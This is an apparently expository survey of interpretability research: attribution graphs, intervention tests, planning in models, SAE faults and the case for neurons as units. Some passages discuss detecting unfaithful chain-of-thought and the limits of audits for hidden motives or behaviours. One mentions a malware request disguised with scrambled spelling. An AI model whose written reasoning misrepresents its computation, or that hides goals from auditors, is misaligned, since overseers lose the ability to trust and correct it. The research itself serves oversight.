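The total input to a feature is exactly the sum of the values on its incoming edges. With values of 5, 2 and −3, the input is 4, and the feature fires if that exceeds its threshold. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path that reaches an error node can't be traced further back.

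Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these rescaled values, the influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + ... = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A path's strength is the product of its edge weights, so a path with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 contributes 0.2. The default setting keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the answer, usually around a tenth of all the nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, this left 55 nodes, while a 95% threshold left 236.

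Another acronym shows why features need to be grouped. A model had to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features responded to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered here. The researchers grouped the three into what they call a supernode. They tried to automate this step, but no method covered all the groupings they needed, so the final diagram depends partly on their judgement.

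### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. The model completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It might have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

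The graph contained both mechanisms. Its main paths were:

- Dallas → Texas → say Austin
- capital → say a capital → say Austin

Each name stands for a group of features, and the "say Austin" features make the token "Austin" more likely. Dallas features also connected directly to the answer, so a shortcut operated alongside the two-step route.

The researchers then tested these paths in Haiku itself by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their original strengths. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the capital features weakened "say a capital" but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

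The best evidence for the intermediate step comes from replacing Texas with another state. The researchers repeated the analysis with Oakland instead of Dallas, which gave them a group of California features. They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce the right capital for the new state. Similar swaps worked for other places, but places that weren't US states needed stronger activation.

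### What interventions add

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about how the model produced its answer to one prompt. The error terms make the adjusted replacement model's output match the original's, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. To test the hypothesis, researchers intervene on the original model and check whether it responds as the graph predicts.

Part of the agreement is automatic because Anthropic's procedure fixes the MLP outputs at altered values up to a chosen layer. If the graph contains the path A → B → C → answer and B lies within that range, suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B. Researchers still need to test whether C and the answer then change too. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence, because the procedure doesn't guarantee them.

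The tests are also coarse. Researchers usually change a whole group of features and try several layer ranges, then use the range with the largest effect. They also freeze attention patterns, so the experiments miss any effect that works by changing what the model attends to.

The attribution graph for 36 + 59 had one path for the last digit of the answer and others for its approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. These results support separate paths for the last digit and the size, but they don't establish exactly how the model calculates the digit.

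Ameisen and colleagues also tested their graphs by ablating every feature on 20 prompts. The graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. In a separate test, they made the same change in the original model and the adjusted replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Claims about nearby features are therefore safer than claims about long chains of features.

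### How often does it work?

Without the error terms, the replacement model often disagrees with the original. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues built for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original in about 50% of cases. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

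Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes. When a graph worked, a trained person could often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting interventions.

Error nodes are one reason a trace can fail. In one case, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what led to the refusal. A safety auditor would often want to understand unusual prompts like this one, but transcoders are likely to imitate the model worst on text unlike their training data.

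Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default but suppressed by familiar names. The researchers had to compare a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" to find these features.

It is also hard to tell whether a mechanism applies beyond a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. Two graphs can therefore contain different features even if the model does much the same thing on both prompts.

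### Tracing attention

When an attribution graph freezes attention patterns, it leaves out the main step in some answers. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph showed that the name came from the earlier "Sally" token, but not why the model attended to that token.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain this. An attention head gives each earlier token a score by comparing its activation x_k with the current token's activation x_q:

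score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

If you write both activations as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = Σ a_i b_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms for biases and errors

Here a_i and b_j are the strengths of features on the current and earlier tokens, and v_i and v_j are their directions. The largest terms show which pairs of features made the head attend to the earlier token. The method also calculates how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph, so researchers know which heads to examine.

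In the Sally example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where the heads calculate attention scores. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

A second example shows how models check a statement. Haiku answers "yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "no" when asked whether it is red. The researchers found one set of attention heads that attended to "banana" when the colour matched and another that did so when it didn't. When they swapped a yellow feature for a red one in the input to these heads, the answer changed from "yes" to "no". They had expected Haiku to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the one in the question.

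The extension gives up some advantages of transcoders. The number of possible routes through attention heads between two distant transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore used residual-stream SAEs at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. The edge's path through the MLP is then nonlinear again, and the estimated influence may hold only for that prompt. The method also doesn't fully explain where a head attends, because attention to a token depends on its score relative to the scores of other tokens. Errors can still hide the source of a feature. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads' attention depended on a "correct answer" feature, but error nodes obscured much of how the model had computed that feature.

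### Do models plan ahead?

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes how Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

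Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used per-layer transcoders and *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for computing, viewing and testing attribution graphs. They say a model is planning only if its representation of a future word causes it both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that fit (backward planning).

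Their simplest test used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue this example with "an" instead of the more common "a", a model needs to anticipate "accountant". The 14B model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a".

The 14B model's graph for this sentence contained accountant features that activated features for saying "an". The researchers tested such features across the dataset:

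- **Ablation:** when a model had correctly chosen "an", removing the features for the planned word made that choice less likely.
- **Amplification:** when a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely. Amplifying random features didn't help.
- **Direct effect only:** when the researchers froze all the other features, so that the planned word could only affect the output directly, the effects were much weaker.

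The last result suggests that the intermediate "say an" features matter, as the graph implied. Changing the planned-word features had almost no effect on examples that needed "a", perhaps because the models output "a" anyway.

The evidence for longer plans was weaker. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 first lines of couplets, and the 14B model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme and inserted features for a different one. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. But the models didn't seem to choose the earlier words of the second line to lead up to the rhyme. With steering still on, they produced the new rhyme about as often when completing their original second line as when completing the one written under steering.

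The larger models did use some features to plan short phrases. For example, a feature for "night" could lead a model to write "in the night". Such features were rare, so the Haiku result doesn't reliably hold in these smaller models. Model size is a plausible reason, since planning improved with size within the Qwen family, but the two studies also used different transcoders and tests.

### From text to images

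In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (2026), Yang, Xiong and colleagues extended the method to Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images as well as text. They trained a transcoder for each of its 34 language-model layers, which took about 60 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Computing a graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on one GPU. Finding example images and texts to interpret the roughly 1,000 features in a graph took another 20 GPU hours.

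In one experiment, researchers showed the model a picture of Mars with the text "This is the planet". They suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated features for Earth that they had found with another picture. The later features and the answer changed to match Earth. The researchers also examined why the model miscounts the fingers on a six-fingered hand. In the graph, features for hands appeared to strongly promote "five" and outweigh those involved in counting the fingers in the picture.

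These interventions are weaker evidence than Anthropic's. Yang and colleagues ran them on a version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs. The results therefore show how that version responds, and the original model might behave differently. They also judged the changes by inspection and acknowledge that the manual work makes quantitative evaluation difficult.

### Checking written reasoning

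Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, but the written steps may not reflect how they reached the answer. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, use attribution graphs to look for such cases. Tracing every token of a long explanation would cost too much, so their method works sentence by sentence:

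1. Discard the tokens about which the model was most certain. From the rest, select a few whose replacement would most change the sentence and the model's next predictions.
2. Trace a small graph back from the last selected token, including only features on the selected tokens.
3. Use a neural network to compress the graph into one vector, and average the model's activations over the whole sentence to get another.
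4. Link the sentences into two networks, one for each kind of vector, and measure how much the networks differ. A large difference suggests that the written reasoning is unfaithful.

The paper reports that its method outperformed the other detectors it tested on four datasets from FaithCoT-Bench, a benchmark for detecting unfaithful reasoning. This suggests the graphs contain useful information, but a high score is hard to interpret. The vectors that represent the written reasoning also come from the model's activations, so the method doesn't directly compare what the model wrote with what it computed. The benchmark's labels rely on observable signs of unfaithfulness, because nobody has a complete record of the model's real reasoning.

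## Are learned features the right units for explaining a model?

Attribution graphs and feature circuits explain a model in terms of features that a separate network learned. The model itself is made of weights, neurons and attention heads, and a dictionary of learned features is one of many ways to describe what they do. If the dictionary divides up the computation differently from the model, an explanation can be tidy but wrong. Dictionaries have several known faults of this kind, and in late 2026 some researchers began to argue for going back to neurons as the units of explanation.

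### Four faults of learned dictionaries

Splitting happens when a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. A small dictionary might have a single feature for days of the week, while a larger one has a feature for each day. Neither dictionary is wrong, but splitting can hide a concept from a method that looks for circuits. Suppose the single feature has an effect of 0.7 on the output for every prompt, and the method keeps features with an average effect above 0.2. After the split, each of the seven features is active on a seventh of the prompts, so its average effect is 0.1 and the method discards them all.

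Absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some cases of a general one and the general one stops firing on them, is harder to notice. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words beginning with S and another for the word "short". The model's activation on "short" is g + s, where g represents the first letter, s represents the rest of the word, and the two are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The SAE could activate both features at strength 1, for a total of 2. It could instead point the "short" feature along g + s and activate only that one, at strength √2 (about 1.41). Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the sparsity penalty favours the second because it uses fewer features and less total strength.

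The general feature for words beginning with S now misses "short", an exception that its label doesn't mention. Ablating this feature doesn't remove the first-letter information on "short", because the other feature now carries it.

Some concepts have no feature in the dictionary. Training favours features that often reduce the reconstruction error. If two features each reduce it by the same amount when they fire, one that fires on 1 token in 1,000 reduces the total error 1,000 times as much as one that fires on 1 in a million. This matters most in audits, which often look for rare things. The SAEs in Anthropic's auditing game had features for individual quirks but none for the motive behind them, so an auditor who finds no feature for a motive can't conclude that the model has no such motive.

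A missing concept also affects the reconstruction error. If a dictionary has no feature for sarcasm, every sarcastic text may leave an error in roughly the same direction. Unlike random noise, such an error contains information that later layers can use. Google DeepMind's probing results suggest that this happens in practice, since a probe trained on reconstructions lost accuracy on unfamiliar prompts. These errors also limit circuit analysis, because nobody can trace a path back through an error node.

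### Different runs, different features

The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs that differed only in these weights and found that many features in one SAE had no close match in another.

One reason to doubt that learned features are the right units is that very different dictionaries can reconstruct activations about equally well. For example, one training run might learn a feature for each day of the week, while another learns one for weekdays and one for weekends. A "Tuesday" feature in the first dictionary is then weak evidence that the model treats Tuesday as a unit.

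Training a second SAE and keeping only the features that recur is a sensible check, though it takes a lot of compute. A recurring feature could still reflect the text used in both runs rather than what the model learned.

### Good scores for untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, separated the model from the text by training SAEs on models that had learned nothing. They used the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and made several versions of each model:

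- the ordinary trained model
- a version with all its weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size
- a version with random weights everywhere except in the vectors for tokens
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token appeared.

They then scored 100 features per SAE with a test called fuzzing. In this test, a language model receives a feature's description and texts with some tokens marked, and predicts whether the feature fires on the marked tokens.

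In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The random versions were also much closer to the trained model than to the control on measures of reconstruction. In the smallest models, the scores did separate the trained and random versions, which is consistent with what Bricken and colleagues had found in a one-layer model.

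A random network can score well because it still gives the same word a similar vector each time. An SAE can learn a feature for that word, and a description such as "the word Tuesday" is easy to write and check. In the control, words had no consistent vectors, so the SAE had no such features to learn.

The features of trained and random models did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as you would expect if features there represent more abstract things. In random models, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The usual scores don't capture this difference, so the researchers recommend routinely using random models as a baseline and separately measuring how abstract features are.

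A reply in the online thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that several interpretability researchers accepted the results but thought the automated labelling procedure explained part of them. That makes the results stronger evidence against the interpretability scores than against SAEs. A feature that reflects only the text can score highly. Ablation and steering are better evidence that a feature matters to the model, because a random model has no useful behaviour to change.

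Reconstruction scores also need a baseline. A simple one sorts activations into clusters and replaces each activation with the centre of its cluster. *stefanhex's shortform* reports that this explains 72% to 87% of the variance in tests with about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters. SAEs often explain more than 90%, so their advantage over clustering is smaller than their scores alone suggest.

### Circuits made of neurons

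Part of the case against using neurons to explain models was that, in earlier comparisons, circuits needed many more neurons than features. This gap disappeared when Arora and colleagues changed two things in the comparison.

Marks and colleagues had treated each coordinate of an activation as a neuron, including the coordinates of an MLP layer's output. Arora and colleagues' main change was to use the values inside the layer, before its final matrix mixes them. Suppose a layer has two neurons with values (3, 0), and the final matrix has the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The output is (1.8, 2.4). Only one neuron was active, but both output coordinates are nonzero, and you can't tell from either one alone which neuron it was.

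The nonlinear function in an MLP acts on each neuron separately, which makes useful quantities more likely to line up with single neurons during training. Nothing similar favors individual coordinates of the MLP's output. Circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits built from features.

A better estimate of each neuron's effect closed the rest of the gap. The researchers replaced integrated gradients, which can be noisy in deep models, with RelP. RelP needs one backward pass instead of ten. It freezes the same parts of the model as an attribution graph, and also the gates inside the MLPs. The researchers used this simplified model only to choose neurons, and tested the circuits in the original Llama 3.1 8B.

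For each of the four kinds of subject-verb sentence, the researchers selected neurons using 300 pairs of prompts and tested them on 40 other pairs. Their nearly perfect circuits used about 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons in the model's MLP layers. Circuits of Llama Scope features were about as small and faithful, even though they could include error nodes, which should have given them an advantage. The conclusion also held when the researchers selected neurons without matched pairs, which are hard to write for most real behaviour.

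They also repeated Anthropic's test with cities, states and capitals. Small groups of neurons in the chat version of the model represented the step from a city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the model's answer. This step was the best-known result from a cross-layer transcoder, and they found it without using a dictionary.

A small circuit can still be hard to understand, since someone has to work out what 200 neurons do. Marks and colleagues reported low interpretability ratings for neurons, but their neurons were coordinates rather than the values inside MLP layers, so the ratings don't show whether such a circuit is readable. Subject-verb agreement is also a simple task, and a circuit of MLP neurons leaves the attention layers unexplained.

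### Models trained to be readable

Another option is to train a model whose computations are untangled from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few input and output connections.

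The researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while keeping the model's loss at a fixed target. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicts code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in an early layer fires on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines which mark comes next.

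A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If this account is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The researchers tested this, and the model made the mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Few circuit studies have used a diagram to find a new failure in this way.

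Weight-sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and OpenAI's researchers think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Setting more weights to zero makes a model of a given size easier to interpret but worse at prediction. Larger models improve on both, but keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. The researchers studied three circuits by hand, which they chose because they seemed simple, and each still took about a day.

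To explain existing models, researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a "bridge" at each layer, made of an encoder and a decoder, that converts one model's activations into the other's. Each bridge is a kind of SAE whose features are the sparse model's activations, so this method also has the problem of reconstruction error. The results so far are preliminary.

### Are neurons already readable?

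In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that most of this untangling is unnecessary. He helped write some of the papers that persuaded the field to give up on neurons. His preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity. In many current models, a neuron's activation is the product of a gate, which is usually near zero, and a value that can be positive or negative. The neuron adds this activation times a fixed vector w to the residual stream, so it can push along w or against it. Counting poles separately is reasonable because they have opposite effects, but it means that a neuron with two unrelated poles, each with one function, counts as two successes.

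Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to respond during training to things related to what it first detected. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it mixed unrelated concepts, as it would under superposition.

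Cammarata's main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an old image classifier, that fires on both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long used it as an example of a neuron that arbitrarily mixes unrelated things. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. It also fires on the corner of a pool table, and round shapes inhibit it. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of 30 October clarifies that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

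Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the 90% figure depends on how strictly you define one job and how many weak activations you count. His 2023 project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable, but it used a different model and standard. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that, with current tools, he judged about 70% of 500 random neurons in GPT-2 XL to have one main meaning. Much of the increase therefore comes from better tools and a broader idea of what a neuron may mean, and less from newer models.

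### The companion paper

Goodfire published more detailed evidence on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token. They ablated the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations on every forward pass. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so a small share of strong activations accounts for most of the neurons' effect on the loss.

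They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by their causes and their effects on later neurons. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the others. Grouping activations this way is better than judging whether the texts look alike, since a neuron can play the same role in texts that seem unrelated to a reader.

AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron, which the researchers tested in three ways:

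| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Predict its activation on each token, and use the predictions in place of the real values | recovers 73% of the restorable damage from ablating it |
| Write new text to activate it | stronger activation than anywhere in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

Random text makes the prediction test fairly easy, because a passage about Colorado differs from most other passages in many ways. The substitution test is harder, because the model has to run on the predicted values instead of the neuron's real ones, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons do have unrelated meanings.

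Two posts from Anthropic's fellows programme, both dated 23 November, reached similar conclusions by looking at what neurons write to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output is the same in both cases, but its inputs have little in common, and an automatic description based on them didn't mention John. Describing a neuron by its inputs can make it look less consistent than it is, and describing a feature that way can similarly mislead someone who wants to use it for steering.

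Changing a single fact usually required changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented related concepts, so the fact was spread out but still readable.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also tested neurons on practical tasks. A Claude agent or a simple search chose the neurons from descriptions, example texts and outputs, without training or labels. The neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. These results are close to what researchers had hoped to get from SAEs, and they required almost none of the compute.

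### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with one meaning too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

This objection is hard to answer with a percentage, because a person given enough freedom can find some description that covers cats, cars and pool tables. Using the descriptions to predict activations is a better test, and Tigges and colleagues' results show that the descriptions weren't merely made up after the fact. The results don't show that each description names a single concept, because a list of two unrelated meanings could predict activations just as well.

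Nanda also doubts that researchers could guarantee they had understood everything a neuron does, according to Hindustan Times. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a dangerous plan only when it fires together with one for socks. An auditor who knew both labels would see nothing wrong. SAE features have the same problem, but it still limits what a catalogue of readable neurons could prove about a model's safety.

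It's also uncertain how far the result extends. Cammarata reports similar findings in Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters. But in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether these techniques work on models with unpublished designs. testingthewaters still expects at least some of the work to carry over.

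### Better dictionaries

Supporters of dictionaries can reply that absorption and splitting are faults of particular designs. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, address both. They divide the dictionary into nested parts, for example the first 1,000 features, the first 4,000 and all 16,000. Each part has to reconstruct the activation by itself, so training minimises

Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty on z)

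where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m features and the sum runs over the sizes of the parts. The smallest part has few features, so it has to learn general ones. The others can add detail.

In the earlier example, "short" has the activation g + s. Suppose the smallest part contains the feature for words beginning with S but not the one for "short". If the general feature does not fire, this part's error is ‖g + s‖² = 2. If it fires at strength 1, the error falls to ‖s‖² = 1. Absorption would reduce the total feature strength from 2 to about 1.41, which would lower an L1 penalty by 0.59λ, but it would also raise this part's error by 1. The general feature therefore keeps firing unless λ is above about 1.7.

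This may explain why Matryoshka SAEs did well on SAEBench's removal tests. One drawback is that training no longer optimizes only for the full dictionary's reconstruction. The nested design also can't supply a feature for a concept if training gave no incentive to learn one. Neuronpedia now hosts public sets of these SAEs, which researchers can use to test how much the design helps.

In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes other designs that look for small groups of directions instead of treating each concept as a single direction. In an image model, a rabbit might take up a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. An ordinary SAE might split such a concept into several features and lose the connection between them. Balsam doesn't expect one tool to work best for every part of a model. He thinks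 MLP neurons are already fairly easy to study, while the residual stream and attention need their own methods.

That division makes sense because the argument for neurons applies only to MLP layers. The residual stream has no obvious units, so anyone describing its contents has to choose directions.

### Which uses depend on the true units?

Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations rather than as a list of the features a model uses. Activations can be divided in more than one useful way, just as a city can have postal districts and school districts with different boundaries.

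On this view, steering doesn't require features to be the model's true units. If amplifying a feature produces the desired behaviour with acceptable side effects, it doesn't matter that another training run would have found a different feature. Likewise, detection only has to be accurate on new data. Suresh and colleagues' energy score gave nearly identical results with SAEs trained from different random starting points.

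Removing a concept doesn't require the model's own units either, but absorption or a large reconstruction error can leave part of the concept behind.

Whether learned features are the right units for an audit depends on the conclusion the auditor draws. OpenAI's researchers used the toxic persona feature as a clue and then checked it by steering, so the feature could be useful even if it was one of several possible ways to describe the change in the model. An auditor who declares a model safe because no worrying feature fired makes a much stronger claim, which holds only if the dictionary is missing nothing important.

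The choice of units matters most for finding circuits, because the units make up the explanation. If a graph shows a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, swapping Texas for California can confirm that the model uses information about the state, but not that "Texas" is one unit in the model or that the graph contains every step. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that finding many concepts that correspond to directions is only weak evidence that everything in a model does. Circuits made of neurons avoid reconstruction error because neurons are part of the model itself, but the model may still use groups of neurons as its units.
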